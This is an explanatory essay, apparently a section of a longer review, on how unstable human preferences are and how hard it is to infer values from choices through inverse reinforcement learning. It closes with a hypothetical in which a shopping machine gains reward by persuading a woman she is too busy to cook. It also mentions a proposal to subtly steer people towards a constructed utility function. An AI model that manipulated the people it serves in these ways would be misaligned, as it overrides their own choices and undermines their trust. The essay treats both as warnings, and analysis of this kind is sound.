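People's broad values seem more stable than their choices in tasks. Psychologists often measure these values with Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires, which ask how much people care about things like security, achievement and helping others. Studies that follow adults for several years, such as a three-year study in New Zealand by Taciano Milfont and colleagues, generally find that people who score higher than others on a value still do so later. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022)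 cites two tests of a questionnaire about five moral concerns, such as harm and loyalty. One found retest correlations between 0.68 and 0.82, and the other between 0.46 and 0.75. But people can easily agree twice that loyalty matters when they don't have to give anything up for it. Stable scores on loyalty and honesty therefore don't tell a preference learner what someone would do when the two conflict.

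### Measuring the same thing another way

People who call themselves bold take barely more risks in tasks than other people do, which suggests that the three kinds of measure don't capture one trait. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between self-descriptions and tasks. Tasks correlated with each other at only 0.08, compared with 0.20 for self-descriptions. Ranking people by their average place across the tasks gave nearly the same result as ranking them at random. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 (0.14–0.19) between any two measures, and of about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds.

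Random error limits how well two measures can agree. The observed correlation should be

r(observed) = r(true)·√(Rₓ·Rᵧ),

where Rₓ and Rᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measures and r(true) is the correlation without error. If self-descriptions and tasks measured exactly the same trait, r(true) would be 1, and we would expect to observe √(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39. A correlation of 0.1 implies that r(true) is only about 0.26. So random error explains part of the disagreement but not most of it. Frey and colleagues made a similar correction with their own data, and the gap between tasks and the other measures remained.

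The same formula is less conclusive about whether different tasks measure the same thing. In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, the average correlation between tasks was 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.25 that their reliability allows. This suggests that the tasks measure roughly the same thing, but unreliably. In Frey and colleagues' data, the average correlation was only 0.08, although reliability would allow 0.46. The difference may come from the choice of tasks, since the panels in Bagaïni and colleagues' data mostly used financial ones, while Frey and colleagues also included the balloon task, a card game and a driving simulation.

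Frey and colleagues then found a general factor, a single score that accounts for as much as possible of what the measures have in common. Its retest correlation was 0.85, higher than that of nearly all the individual measures. Their statistical model explained only 31% of all the variation. The general factor accounted for 61% of that explained part, and more specific factors, such as risk-taking with health, with money or at work, accounted for the rest. The general factor explained almost none of the variation in tasks. These results give some support to each side, since people do seem to have a general attitude to risk, but someone who invests boldly may still drive carefully.

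Self-descriptions contain real information and don't agree only because people repeat the same flattering picture of themselves. Frey and colleagues support this with evidence about impulsivity, a related trait. People's reports about themselves had a correlation of about 0.5 with other people's reports about them, compared with about 0.1 for tasks. Self-descriptions still leave a lot out, as *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* reports.

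### Changing the question

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two bets and, separately, to put a price on each. Suppose the safer bet is an 80% chance of $10 and the long shot is a 10% chance of $90. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, for example $7 for the safer bet and $9 for the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

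No utility function can produce this pattern. A bet's price is the amount of money c that a person likes exactly as much as the bet, so u(c) equals the bet's expected utility. The bet with the higher expected utility should therefore get the higher price. If someone's prices were accurate, a dealer could sell her the long shot for $9, swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buy the safe bet back for $7.

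The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that the effect came from flaws in the psychologists' experiments, such as a lack of real incentives. They paid participants according to their decisions and found reversals anyway. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot. One explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

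Tversky and colleagues found that most people chose the safe bet but most priced the long shot higher. Random error would make some people's prices disagree with their choices, but it shouldn't produce opposite majorities. A defender of utility functions can say that people's choices reveal what they want and that people are bad at pricing. That may be right, but someone has to decide which answers to trust. If so, a learner that had only the prices would get the preference backwards.

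An arbitrary number, which psychologists call an anchor, can also influence how much people are willing to pay. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published an experiment in 2003 in which students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. For each of several products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard, the students said whether they would pay that price, and then named the most they would pay. Students whose digits were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product.

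The students still offered more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one, whatever their digits were. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, because people knew how the goods compared but not what they were worth in dollars. This weakens the evidence from experiments like Choi and colleagues', since someone can be consistent throughout a session even if their starting point was arbitrary.

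Later studies suggest that anchors matter less than this. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported only weak effects in 2012. In 2014, Maniadis and two colleagues repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Oscar Bergman and colleagues found anchoring among Swedish students in 2010, though it was weaker in those who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Preference reversals are therefore better evidence than anchoring that the way a question is asked influences the answer.

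Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already hold. As Frey and colleagues describe this view, people respond to the queries and cues in front of them and to their own internal state. This would explain why different tasks give conflicting results, because a balloon that might burst and a table of odds draw attention to different things. But people must construct their answers from something. The students seem to have already had a ranking of the wines, and only the dollar amounts came from the experiment.

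### Moral questions, asked more than once

People expect moral judgements to stay the same unless there is a reason to change them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether they do, using six dilemmas in which one person must die for five others to live. They asked 288 people to rate from 1 to 7 whether someone should act, then asked them again about a week later. The overall retest correlation was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other.

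Most of the changes in ratings don't look like the result of reflection. Among the 241 people who came back for a third round, those who had changed a rating were more likely to change it again. Only 16% of people said that thinking or talking about a dilemma had changed their mind, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings.

Engineers who want AI systems to follow people's moral views often ask each person only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether that is enough. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies ran ten sessions over two weeks, and 52 people completed enough of them to be included in the analysis. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session in a different order. People gave their usual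 answer over 99% of the time for pairs that nearly everyone agreed on, and 86–88% of the time for pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, but those models were trained on all of each person's sessions and so were more accurate. The small gap is therefore not quite a fair measure of how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others. Even for a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly, the models agreed only 89% of the time, so 11 of the 20 points of disagreement between models of the same person could come from the modelling.

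Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the study on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, more often for pairs that involved more trade-offs. These 404 may have been unusually careful, so the true figures could be higher.

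Some participants relied more and more on the feature they cared about most, such as the number of children a patient had. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone, although an engineer would want to ignore the effects of tiredness and learn from a considered view. Models also predicted the unstable participants' choices less accurately. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person, the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

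### People who rate AI systems

Raters who compare chatbot answers face the same difficulty, but Boerstler and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to whether people agree with themselves. Most of the evidence is about agreement between raters. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that when human comparisons on 100 prompts were repeated, the two rounds agreed 67.4% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.38. One model won 71% of the Spanish comparisons in the first round and 83% in the second. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five judges gave the same answer for about a quarter of the items. Even if each judge independently had a 76% chance of giving the most common answer, all five would give it only 25% of the time.

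In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI answers were, and saw some pairs again after a long delay with the answers in the opposite order. Each rater's judgements were highly stable, but different raters agreed only modestly, with a score of 0.37 for overall similarity on a scale much like kappa's. If the same is true of preferences between answers, much of the disagreement in chatbot training data comes from lasting differences between people. But judging similarity may be easier than judging quality, because it doesn't require weighing accuracy against friendliness.

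### Noise or no stored preference

A noisy chooser with a fixed utility function will also change her answers. If she picks Patient A with probability p each time, two of her answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). With a utility gap of 1 and β = 1, p is 73% and her answers differ 39% of the time. With a gap of 3, p is 95% and they differ 9% of the time. She should therefore change her answer more often when the gap is smaller, and Boerstler and colleagues found this pattern. For the pairs that divided people, respondents whose estimated scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43. Noise can also explain why people who changed a rating in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study tended to change it again, since they were probably the ones closest to the middle.

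But someone who has a gap in her preferences, or constructs them on the spot, would also hesitate over the hardest cases. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, which suggests that most of these departures weren't careless slips. They could have been weighing two nearly equal patients or working out a view for the first time.

Averaging several tasks is a better test of whether random error makes preferences look unstable. If the tasks measure one stable trait and each adds its own random error, the errors should largely cancel when researchers combine them. Four equally good measures with a retest correlation of 0.46 each should together reach (4 × 0.46)/(1 + 3 × 0.46) ≈ 0.77. Frey and colleagues found such a gain in stability for a general factor extracted mostly from self-descriptions and reported habits, but not much gain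 when they combined people's choices between lotteries into one factor. Random error therefore explains the instability well for people's general attitude to risk and poorly for their choices between particular gambles.

The general factor's retest correlation of 0.85 contradicts the view that people store no attitudes and build their answers entirely from the question, because differences between people would not last if that were true. A less extreme view is that people store several attitudes and the situation determines which ones they use. This view predicts stable answers within each situation and weak agreement between situations, even after correcting for noise. The evidence on risk fits this fairly well, though the tasks' low reliability makes it hard to be sure they reflect any stored attitude.

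A researcher would have to repeat the same question under different conditions to separate these explanations for one person. Suppose a woman sees the same two patients twelve times and picks Patient A six times. If her choices are noise, the six will be scattered at random. If she changed her mind, most of them will cluster at the beginning or the end. If she is responding to the presentation, she may pick Patient A whenever his children are listed first. Both kidney studies shuffled the order of the features, so any effect of order would count as instability, along with noise and changes of mind. Showing her the pair six times in each order would reveal whether the order mattered.

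## What choice data can and cannot identify

Suppose researchers recorded everything done by the woman who picked Patient A six times out of twelve, until they could predict her next act, or at least its probability, in any situation. Much of the dispute over noise and habits comes from short records, but even this complete record wouldn't settle what she wants, because it would contain only acts. To infer her wants from it, a learner also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how wants lead to acts.

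### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, their name for the behavioural model. The planner contains all her skills, habits and biases, and it turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what she does in each situation. A learner that knows π perfectly must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the record of choices cannot rule out any reward function.

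Take the man who always eats fruit at work and chocolate at the cinema. An observer might reasonably conclude that he prefers fruit and that the cinema triggers an old habit, or that he prefers chocolate and eats fruit at work because his colleagues are watching. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three much stranger pairs that fit any behaviour equally well. In his case, they would be:

- He wants nothing. His reward is zero everywhere, and his planner produces these choices regardless.
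- He wants exactly what he does. Fruit at work and chocolate at the cinema are worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and he always takes whatever has the highest immediate reward.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he does. Fruit at work and chocolate at the cinema are worth −1, everything else is worth 0, and he always takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward.

If he wants exactly what he does, he never makes a mistake, but if he wants to avoid what he does, he makes one every time he eats. Watching him in more places won't help, because his behaviour at weddings, for example, only adds entries to the policy, and all three pairs can be extended to cover them.

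A machine that acts on such a record can do a lot of harm. Its regret is the difference between the reward it could have obtained for someone and the reward it did obtain. Suppose it stocks the man's fridge, and each food is worth between −1 and 1 to him. If it buys only fruit, worth −1 to him, when chocolate is worth 1, its regret is 2, the largest possible. Buying only chocolate carries the same risk. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved in 2017 that for any policy there is a reward function that makes the expected regret at least half the largest possible. Without assumptions about the planner, the machine can't rule that function out.

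We can describe the man as having a stable utility function and a bias at the cinema, or as having two motives. Both descriptions fit every choice he makes, so the theorem doesn't favour either side of the dispute about human values.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that their impossibility result still holds if a learner favours the pair of planner and reward function with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the pair. A preference for simple answers usually gets round results of this kind. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one.

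Suppose a program that specifies the man's true tastes and weaknesses takes 10,000 lines. One more line can run his planner on his reward function, which gives his policy. A few more can pair that policy with a reward of zero, or assign a reward of 1 to every act in it. The programs for these strange pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the true one. Reversing the sign of both the true reward function and the true planner is just as easy, and the result describes him as wanting the opposite of what he really wants and always failing to get it. A learner that gives equal weight to a reward function and its negative will expect fruit and chocolate to be worth the same to him.

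This argument assumes a programming language in which those extra steps are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair could be written as a single symbol, but they would already have to know which pair was true.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the strange pairs are much shorter than the true one. A program for the true pair has to quantify every bias, including how much an irrelevant number raises what the man will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. It also has to specify what counts as a mistake. People disagreed about which choices were rational when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked them about Allais's gambles in 1974, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The conjecture is plausible, but the main result doesn't depend on it, because a learner that relies on simplicity fails even if the pairs are nearly equal in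 length.

One objection is that people infer one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a learner with a few of them could infer the rest from data. Armstrong has since proposed a way of choosing them.

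### When the learner has the right model

Most IRL algorithms assume a particular planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what these algorithms could recover from a complete record of choices under three models, in which a person always acts optimally, follows the Boltzmann rule, or maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour (maximum causal entropy). The bonus roughly models someone who allows for her own slips, for example by choosing a direct train over a slightly faster journey with tight connections.

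We can solve each model for the reward. Let P(a|s) be how often she takes act a in situation s, γ the discount on later rewards, V(s) the value of being in situation s, and V⁺(s, a) the average value of the situations that act a might lead to from s.

| Model | Rewards that fit a complete record |
|---|---|
| Optimal | r(s, a) ≤ V(s) − γV⁺(s, a), with equality exactly for the acts she takes |
| Boltzmann | r(s, a) = ln(P(a\|s)/P(a*\|s))/β + V(s) − γV⁺(s, a), where a* is her most frequent act in s |
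| Maximum entropy | r(s, a) = ln P(a\|s)/β + V(s) − γV⁺(s, a) |

In all three rows, V can be any function that gives each situation a number. Choices narrow down the reward least under the optimal model, because an act she never takes could be worse by 0.01 or by 100. That row also assumes that when several acts are equally good, she sometimes takes each of them. Without this assumption, a reward of zero would fit too.

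Suppose a woman sometimes books a concert ticket and then goes to the concert the next day, with no discounting (γ = 1). If staying at home is worth 0, she might value the booking at 0 and the concert at 2, the booking at 2 and the concert at 0, or the booking at −3 and the concert at 5. The total is 2 in each case, so all three sets of values predict the same choices. Now suppose the organisers start cancelling concerts after people have booked. A machine that had learned that the booking was worth 2 would keep buying her tickets.

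Chance outcomes produce a similar ambiguity. Someone who buys raffle tickets might value a ticket at 1 for its own sake, or value the prize at 10 and have a one in ten chance of winning it. Her purchases would be the same in both cases until the odds changed. Skalse and Abate conclude that, under all three models, the ambiguity is harmless if a machine uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but good results are not guaranteed in a new environment.

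Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can always fit the maximum-entropy model perfectly by setting the value function V to zero, which makes the reward for each act the natural logarithm of how often a person chooses it. If she eats fruit on 73% of days and chocolate on the rest, fruit gets a reward of −0.31 and chocolate −1.31. These rewards only restate her behaviour, as does assuming that a person wants exactly what they do.

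Economists often fix V by assuming that they know the reward of one act in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised-fiction readers that assumes giving up on a story is worth 0 and leads to nothing further. If an assumption like this is wrong, the model will still fit every observed choice, but its predictions about new situations may fail. Another approach is watching the same person in two environments. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this fixes the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough in where acts lead. For example, a learner could see whether the concert-goer still books when half the concerts are cancelled. This method still depends on the assumed planner being right.

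### When the model is slightly wrong

A wrong β in the model does little damage because it only rescales the estimate of the woman's rewards. The scale matters, though, when the machine compares those rewards with something measured separately, such as the nuisance of asking her a question.

An error in the discount can be much worse. Suppose the true γ is 0.95 and the learner assumes 0.9. Under the Boltzmann model, the learner will find a reward of the form

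r′ = A + V − 0.9V⁺ = (A + V − 0.95V⁺) + 0.05V⁺,

where A stands for the logarithm term in the table. The part in brackets is equivalent to her true reward. The rest, 0.05V⁺, is a bonus for reaching certain situations, and nothing in the record limits its size. If the algorithm settles on a V of 100 for holding a ticket, booking gets a bonus of 5. The two errors cancel while the machine plans with the same wrong discount in the same environment. If an engineer later corrects the discount but keeps the learned reward, the machine will start buying tickets she doesn't want.

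A mistake about where acts lead has the same effect, since it also leaves behind a multiple of V. Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions for each standard model to tolerate an error, and find that even mild errors in the discount or in the assumed consequences of acts can, in the worst case, make the inferred reward very wrong. If she cares only about the music, a learner that allowed rewards only for hearing music would avoid this mistake, because it couldn't attach a bonus to the ticket.

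Skalse and Abate also cite Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found in 2020 that a learner can make serious errors if it misjudges which options a person was choosing between. The same problem arose with Bob, who kept taking the old route home and may never have considered the shortcut.

### Learning the bias along with the reward

One response is to build better models of how people go wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had an algorithm consider a range of models of people, including some who lack information and some who give too much weight to immediate rewards. The algorithm inferred a person's preferences and weaknesses together. Volunteers in their experiments didn't assume that people value most what they choose most, and the more realistic models came closer to the volunteers' judgements.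 This is good evidence that an algorithm can reproduce people's normative assumptions. It doesn't show that the judgements were right, and Evans and his colleagues call for a better standard.

In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested IRL with many models from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan's team found that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that reducing the mismatch between the model and actual behaviour reduces the errors. This is more encouraging than the worst-case results, though a researcher must still know roughly which biases to include.

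Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that assumed she was pursuing short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing all night, and delete her draft so she could do it again.

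Their experiments simulated walkers on random 14 × 14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The walkers included an optimal planner and five biased ones, each with and without random noise. One biased walker took a detour around a small reward that would otherwise have tempted it to stop, like the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. The researchers measured what share of the maximum reward a machine would collect if it acted on what it had inferred.

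The method needed two assumptions. The first was that a walker plans in the same way on all similar grids. The second was either that the learner already knew the walker's rewards on some grids, or that the walker was close to optimal, in which case the network started as a copy of an optimal planner. Averaged over the twelve walkers, the learner collected 89.5% of the maximum reward when it knew the rewards on some grids and 86.4% when it started from an optimal planner. A similar network that assumed the Boltzmann rule throughout collected 79.7%, and one that assumed optimal behaviour collected 67.0%.

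When the network learned the planner and the rewards together without a starting point, the machine collected only 2.6%. This version still correctly predicted 72% of the optimal walker's moves on new grids with the same rewards, compared with 62–64% for the versions that had recovered useful rewards. It also collected the same 2.6% for every walker, as one would expect if it had learned to predict moves without using the rewards. The result illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the version that predicted moves best had learned almost nothing useful about what the walker wanted.

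Despite these averages, Shah and colleagues concluded that a neural network's inaccuracy outweighs what it gains by adapting to biases. For the optimal walker, an exact planning calculation collected 98.1%, while the learned planners collected about 87%. Their figures support this conclusion for the walkers without noise, but for the noisy walkers the exact calculation averaged only 48%, compared with 92% for the network that knew some of the rewards.

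The bigger difficulty is the assumption that people plan the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this assumption strong because people may have heuristics for particular domains. Gigerenzer's adaptive toolbox implies that they do. If the man follows a habit at the cinema but weighs his options at work, the machine can learn little about how he decides in one place from how he decides in the other.

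### People who are still learning

All these models assume that the person already knows what she likes. Someone who has just started watching films may try several genres before she learns that she prefers thrillers, and a model that treats each early choice as a settled preference will infer her preferences incorrectly.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer could infer from a person's choices alone. It first assumes only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average reward she misses per choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then identify her favourite option by assuming that her latest choice is the best one, but can't recover the rest of her preferences. For example, if she watches thrillers every night from the start, the observer can't tell whether she loves thrillers and dislikes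 everything else or likes all genres equally, because she misses no reward in either case.

The observer can recover much more if she follows the Boltzmann rule and her estimates of what she likes approach the truth. If her choices settle at 70% thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% documentaries, and β = 1, the logarithms of these shares, shifted to add up to zero, give rewards of 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the errors of this method, and the average error shrinks as the record grows, as long as she keeps choosing every genre reasonably often. They prove similar results for situations that change with her choices, but their claims about some other measures of error remain conjectures. They also acknowledge that the Boltzmann rule doesn't capture people's limited ability to work out what is best.

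People's choices while they are still learning can also reveal preferences that their settled behaviour does not. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example similar to a machine with two unlabelled buttons, each of which delivers fruit or chocolate with equal probability. Someone who knows this presses either button at random, so her choices reveal nothing about her tastes. A newcomer who thinks the buttons differ will tend to press the same one again after getting what she likes and switch after getting what she doesn't. An observer who sees both her presses and what she gets can therefore infer her tastes.

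In their simulations on a 5 × 5 grid, the observer had to identify an agent's reward function from 25 candidates, so guessing gave each a probability of 4%. When the observer assumed that a learning agent had nothing left to learn, it gave the right function a probability barely above 4%. When it modelled learning but got a detail of the learning rule wrong, that probability was at least 20% in many cases. This suggests that a system inferring a person's values from their choices should at least allow for the possibility that the person is still learning. But the agents were simple algorithms, and those whose choices contained little noise were more informative when they had already finished learning.

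### Fruit when sated, chocolate when hungry

Suppose a woman picks fruit over chocolate 70% of the time when she is sated and 20% of the time when she is hungry. A learner is given 50 choices from each state, in which she picks fruit 35 times when sated and 10 times when hungry. If it pools them, fruit makes up 45 of the 100 choices, and the estimated value of fruit over chocolate is ln(45/55) = −0.20, taking β as 1. This estimate implies that she slightly prefers chocolate and predicts that she picks fruit 45% of the time in either state.

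If the record includes hunger, the learner can fit each state separately. The estimates are ln(70/30) = 0.85 when she is sated and ln(20/80) = −1.39 when she is hungry. These make the observed choices more than 500,000 times as likely as the pooled estimate does, so the data clearly show that hunger matters. The data also rule out that she always prefers fruit and is just noisier when hungry, because with any positive β she would then pick fruit at least half the time.

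We can't tell from her choices whether hunger changes what she wants or only what she does. Under one planner, her stable value for fruit is 0.85, and hunger pushes her towards chocolate by 2.23. Under another, her stable value for fruit is −1.39, and being sated pushes her towards fruit by 2.23, perhaps because she feels she ought to eat well. Shard theorists could say that a different motive is active in each state and that neither number is her real preference. All three accounts predict the same choices, but a machine doing her weekly shop would buy fruit under the first and chocolate under the second. Under the third, it would need some way to weigh the two motives.

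A defender of utility functions can write a single reward that depends on hunger, with fruit worth 0.85 when she is sated and −1.39 when she is hungry. This reward fits her choices perfectly but, like a list of what the man eats in each place, it can't predict what she will pick when she is half hungry or ill. If the value of fruit falls linearly with hunger, it is −0.27 when she is half hungry, and she picks fruit 43% of the time. If the value switches at some threshold, she picks fruit either 70% or 20% of the time, depending on which side of the threshold she is on.

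The learner therefore needs further assumptions, and they don't all come from the same place:

| Assumption | Who can supply it | Whether her choices can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger matters and her mood doesn't | An engineer or psychologist | Yes, if the record includes both |
| The effect rises evenly with hunger | An engineer or psychologist | Yes, by watching her when she is half hungry |
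| She knows what is in each lunch box | Whoever runs the test, by letting her look | Partly, by comparing her choices before and after she looks |
| Her sated choices represent what she wants | The woman herself | No |

The rules of a game can specify the goal, whereas the woman choosing lunch has to supply her own. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that treats winning the game as worth 1 and losing it as worth 0. With the reward known, the researchers could use the players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

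If an engineer counts the choices she makes when full and treats the others as errors, the machine will act on the engineer's idea of what she values. Asking her which choices she stands by is better, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that how people judge their own values varies with things as trivial as the order of the questions. Her answer might also depend on whether she has eaten, so the learner should ask her both before and after lunch.

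## What to learn if there is no single reward

Suppose the woman stands by choosing fruit when the learner asks her after lunch, but stands by choosing chocolate when it asks her before lunch. The learner still has to do her weekly shopping, so it needs an objective even if no single reward explains both answers.

### Building a utility function from fragments

Armstrong proposed in 2019 that if people don't have a utility function, engineers should build one for them. He wants a utility function because he expects it to stay stable when an AI system modifies itself. He would build it from partial preferences, which are the comparisons a person makes in her head between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Because these comparisons are part of how she thinks, and not only of what she does, they get around the theorem he proved with Mindermann. He acknowledges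 that calling them her preferences is still a normative assumption.

The construction has four main steps:

1. Ask her short hypothetical questions, too short to change her mind, and record each partial preference with its strength.
2. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations she has never considered. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
3. Put the groups on a common scale and add them up.
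4. Let her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights.

The main objection is that the engineers' choice of construction rules can decide the result. Suppose her liking for the taste of chocolate has a weight of 3, her preference for fruit on health grounds has a weight of 2, and she wishes she cared more about her health. Armstrong's recipe lets the engineers decide how much such a wish counts. Fruit wins by 4 to 3 if the wish doubles the weight, but chocolate wins by 3 to 2.5 if it raises the weight by only a quarter.

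Armstrong admits that the process involves many arbitrary choices. He hopes they won't matter much, because any version would include her strongest preferences, such as not wanting everyone killed, and so would avoid disasters. That is a fair answer about disasters, but it doesn't help with the fruit. He also lets her views about the process affect it, but the engineers still need a rule for combining those views.

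A believer in a single utility function could accept most of these steps as a way to estimate it, but would say that if one version buys fruit and the other buys chocolate, at least one of them has got her wrong. Armstrong thinks there is no further fact for either version to get wrong. If she looks at the finished function and rejects it, the believer would take that as evidence of an error. Armstrong, however, expects people to reject almost any machine's account of what they really want, partly because a machine imposed it. He suggests involving her in the construction, and even raises the possibility of steering her subtly towards the result if engineers are confident that it's safe. One reader objected that she would trust the machine less if she found out.

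### Rankings that hold everywhere

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method that needs no weights. Under it, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose the man who eats fruit at work and chocolate at the cinema never eats crackers in either place when he could have fruit or chocolate. Fruit and chocolate then both rank above crackers, but neither ranks above the other.

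These rankings can't form a cycle, as long as people choose something from every menu. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, a person facing all three couldn't choose any of them, because each would be ruled out by one of the others.

This method may leave few rankings. If the man absent-mindedly takes a cracker once in a thousand visits, crackers no longer rank below anything he turned down on that visit. Under the Boltzmann rule, every option has some chance of being chosen, so a long enough record would leave no rankings at all. A defender of utility functions can accept every ranking that remains and still object that the method ignores the other 999 visits.

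Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If an economist discards the cinema visits, fruit ranks above chocolate. Edelman and colleagues object to such corrections because the choices alone don't determine which circumstances to exclude. The economist also has to judge what is good for people.

The economist Robert Sugden argued in a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux that economists who make such corrections imagine a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that a faulty psychological shell distorts. Sugden and his coauthors found no psychological theory to support this picture. Suppose a customer takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria puts at the front. Economists might call one of these choices a mistake, but she might still choose the same way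 after reasoning better. She knows what cake and fruit are, and the first one she sees appeals to her more.

Sugden would rather ask whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want. This question suits a machine that offers people options, but it is much less useful for one that must choose a few things for them, such as one stocking a small fridge.

The defender can point out that people sometimes recognise their mistakes, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did. Sugden can answer that the existence of some mistakes doesn't show that people have a complete set of underlying true preferences. The cafeteria could show the customer both of her choices and ask which she stands by. If she says fruit wherever the fruit is, the defender is right about her, but if her answer depends on the display, she has no underlying ranking of the two foods.

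### Several values at once

A machine could instead keep a person's values separate. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a list of values that matter in some setting and give each its own reward function. Their algorithms learn what each value means in practice and how much weight each person gives it. They tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The weights are harder to learn when the same choice tends to satisfy more than one value. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a driver who takes it doesn't reveal whether she cares about speed or cost.

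Because the method adds the values up with fixed weights, each person ends up with a single reward after all. A believer in utility functions can therefore accept it whole, but the sum leaves out some sensible people. The woman choosing between jobs gave the capital 8 for career and 2 for family, her home town 3 and 7, and the regional office 5 and 4. If career has weight w and family has weight 1 − w, the totals are

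capital: 2 + 6w; home town: 7 − 4w; regional office: 4 + w.

The home town beats the regional office whenever w is below 0.6, and the capital beats it whenever w is above 0.4, so the regional office never comes first. Someone who chooses it because its worst score is the least bad of the three has an understandable reason, but a learner with fixed weights can only treat her choice as noise.

The learner could also keep the range of weights that described the gap in her preferences, 0.4 to 0.6, and act for her only when every weight in that range leads to the same choice. If a raise lifts the capital's career score to 8.5, the weights still lead to different choices, so the learner leaves the decision to her.

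Someone who thinks she has one utility function can read the range as the learner's uncertainty about a single exact weight. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the job in the capital scores 5.25 against 5, so a machine that had to decide without asking her would accept it. A researcher could test this reading by continuing to ask her similar questions. The range should narrow towards one number if she has an exact weight, and stop narrowing before that if she has a gap in her preferences.

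### One task at a time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an ordinary reward function is good enough for tasks where people readily trade one thing off against another. Their examples include buying groceries, where people weigh quality against cost, and planning a trip, where they weigh time against comfort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't expect a reward learned in one task to work in others.

One could instead learn a reward for each context and let the machine switch between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a machine which adds up its rewards over all contexts is rewarded for steering people into those where rewards are easier to earn. Suppose the shopping machine earns 0.9 in a week when the woman asks for ready meals, and 0.6 in a week when she asks for a low-cholesterol menu, which is harder to get right. Over ten weeks, it would earn 9 from ready meals or 6 from low-cholesterol menus,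 so it gains 3 by persuading her that she is too busy to cook.

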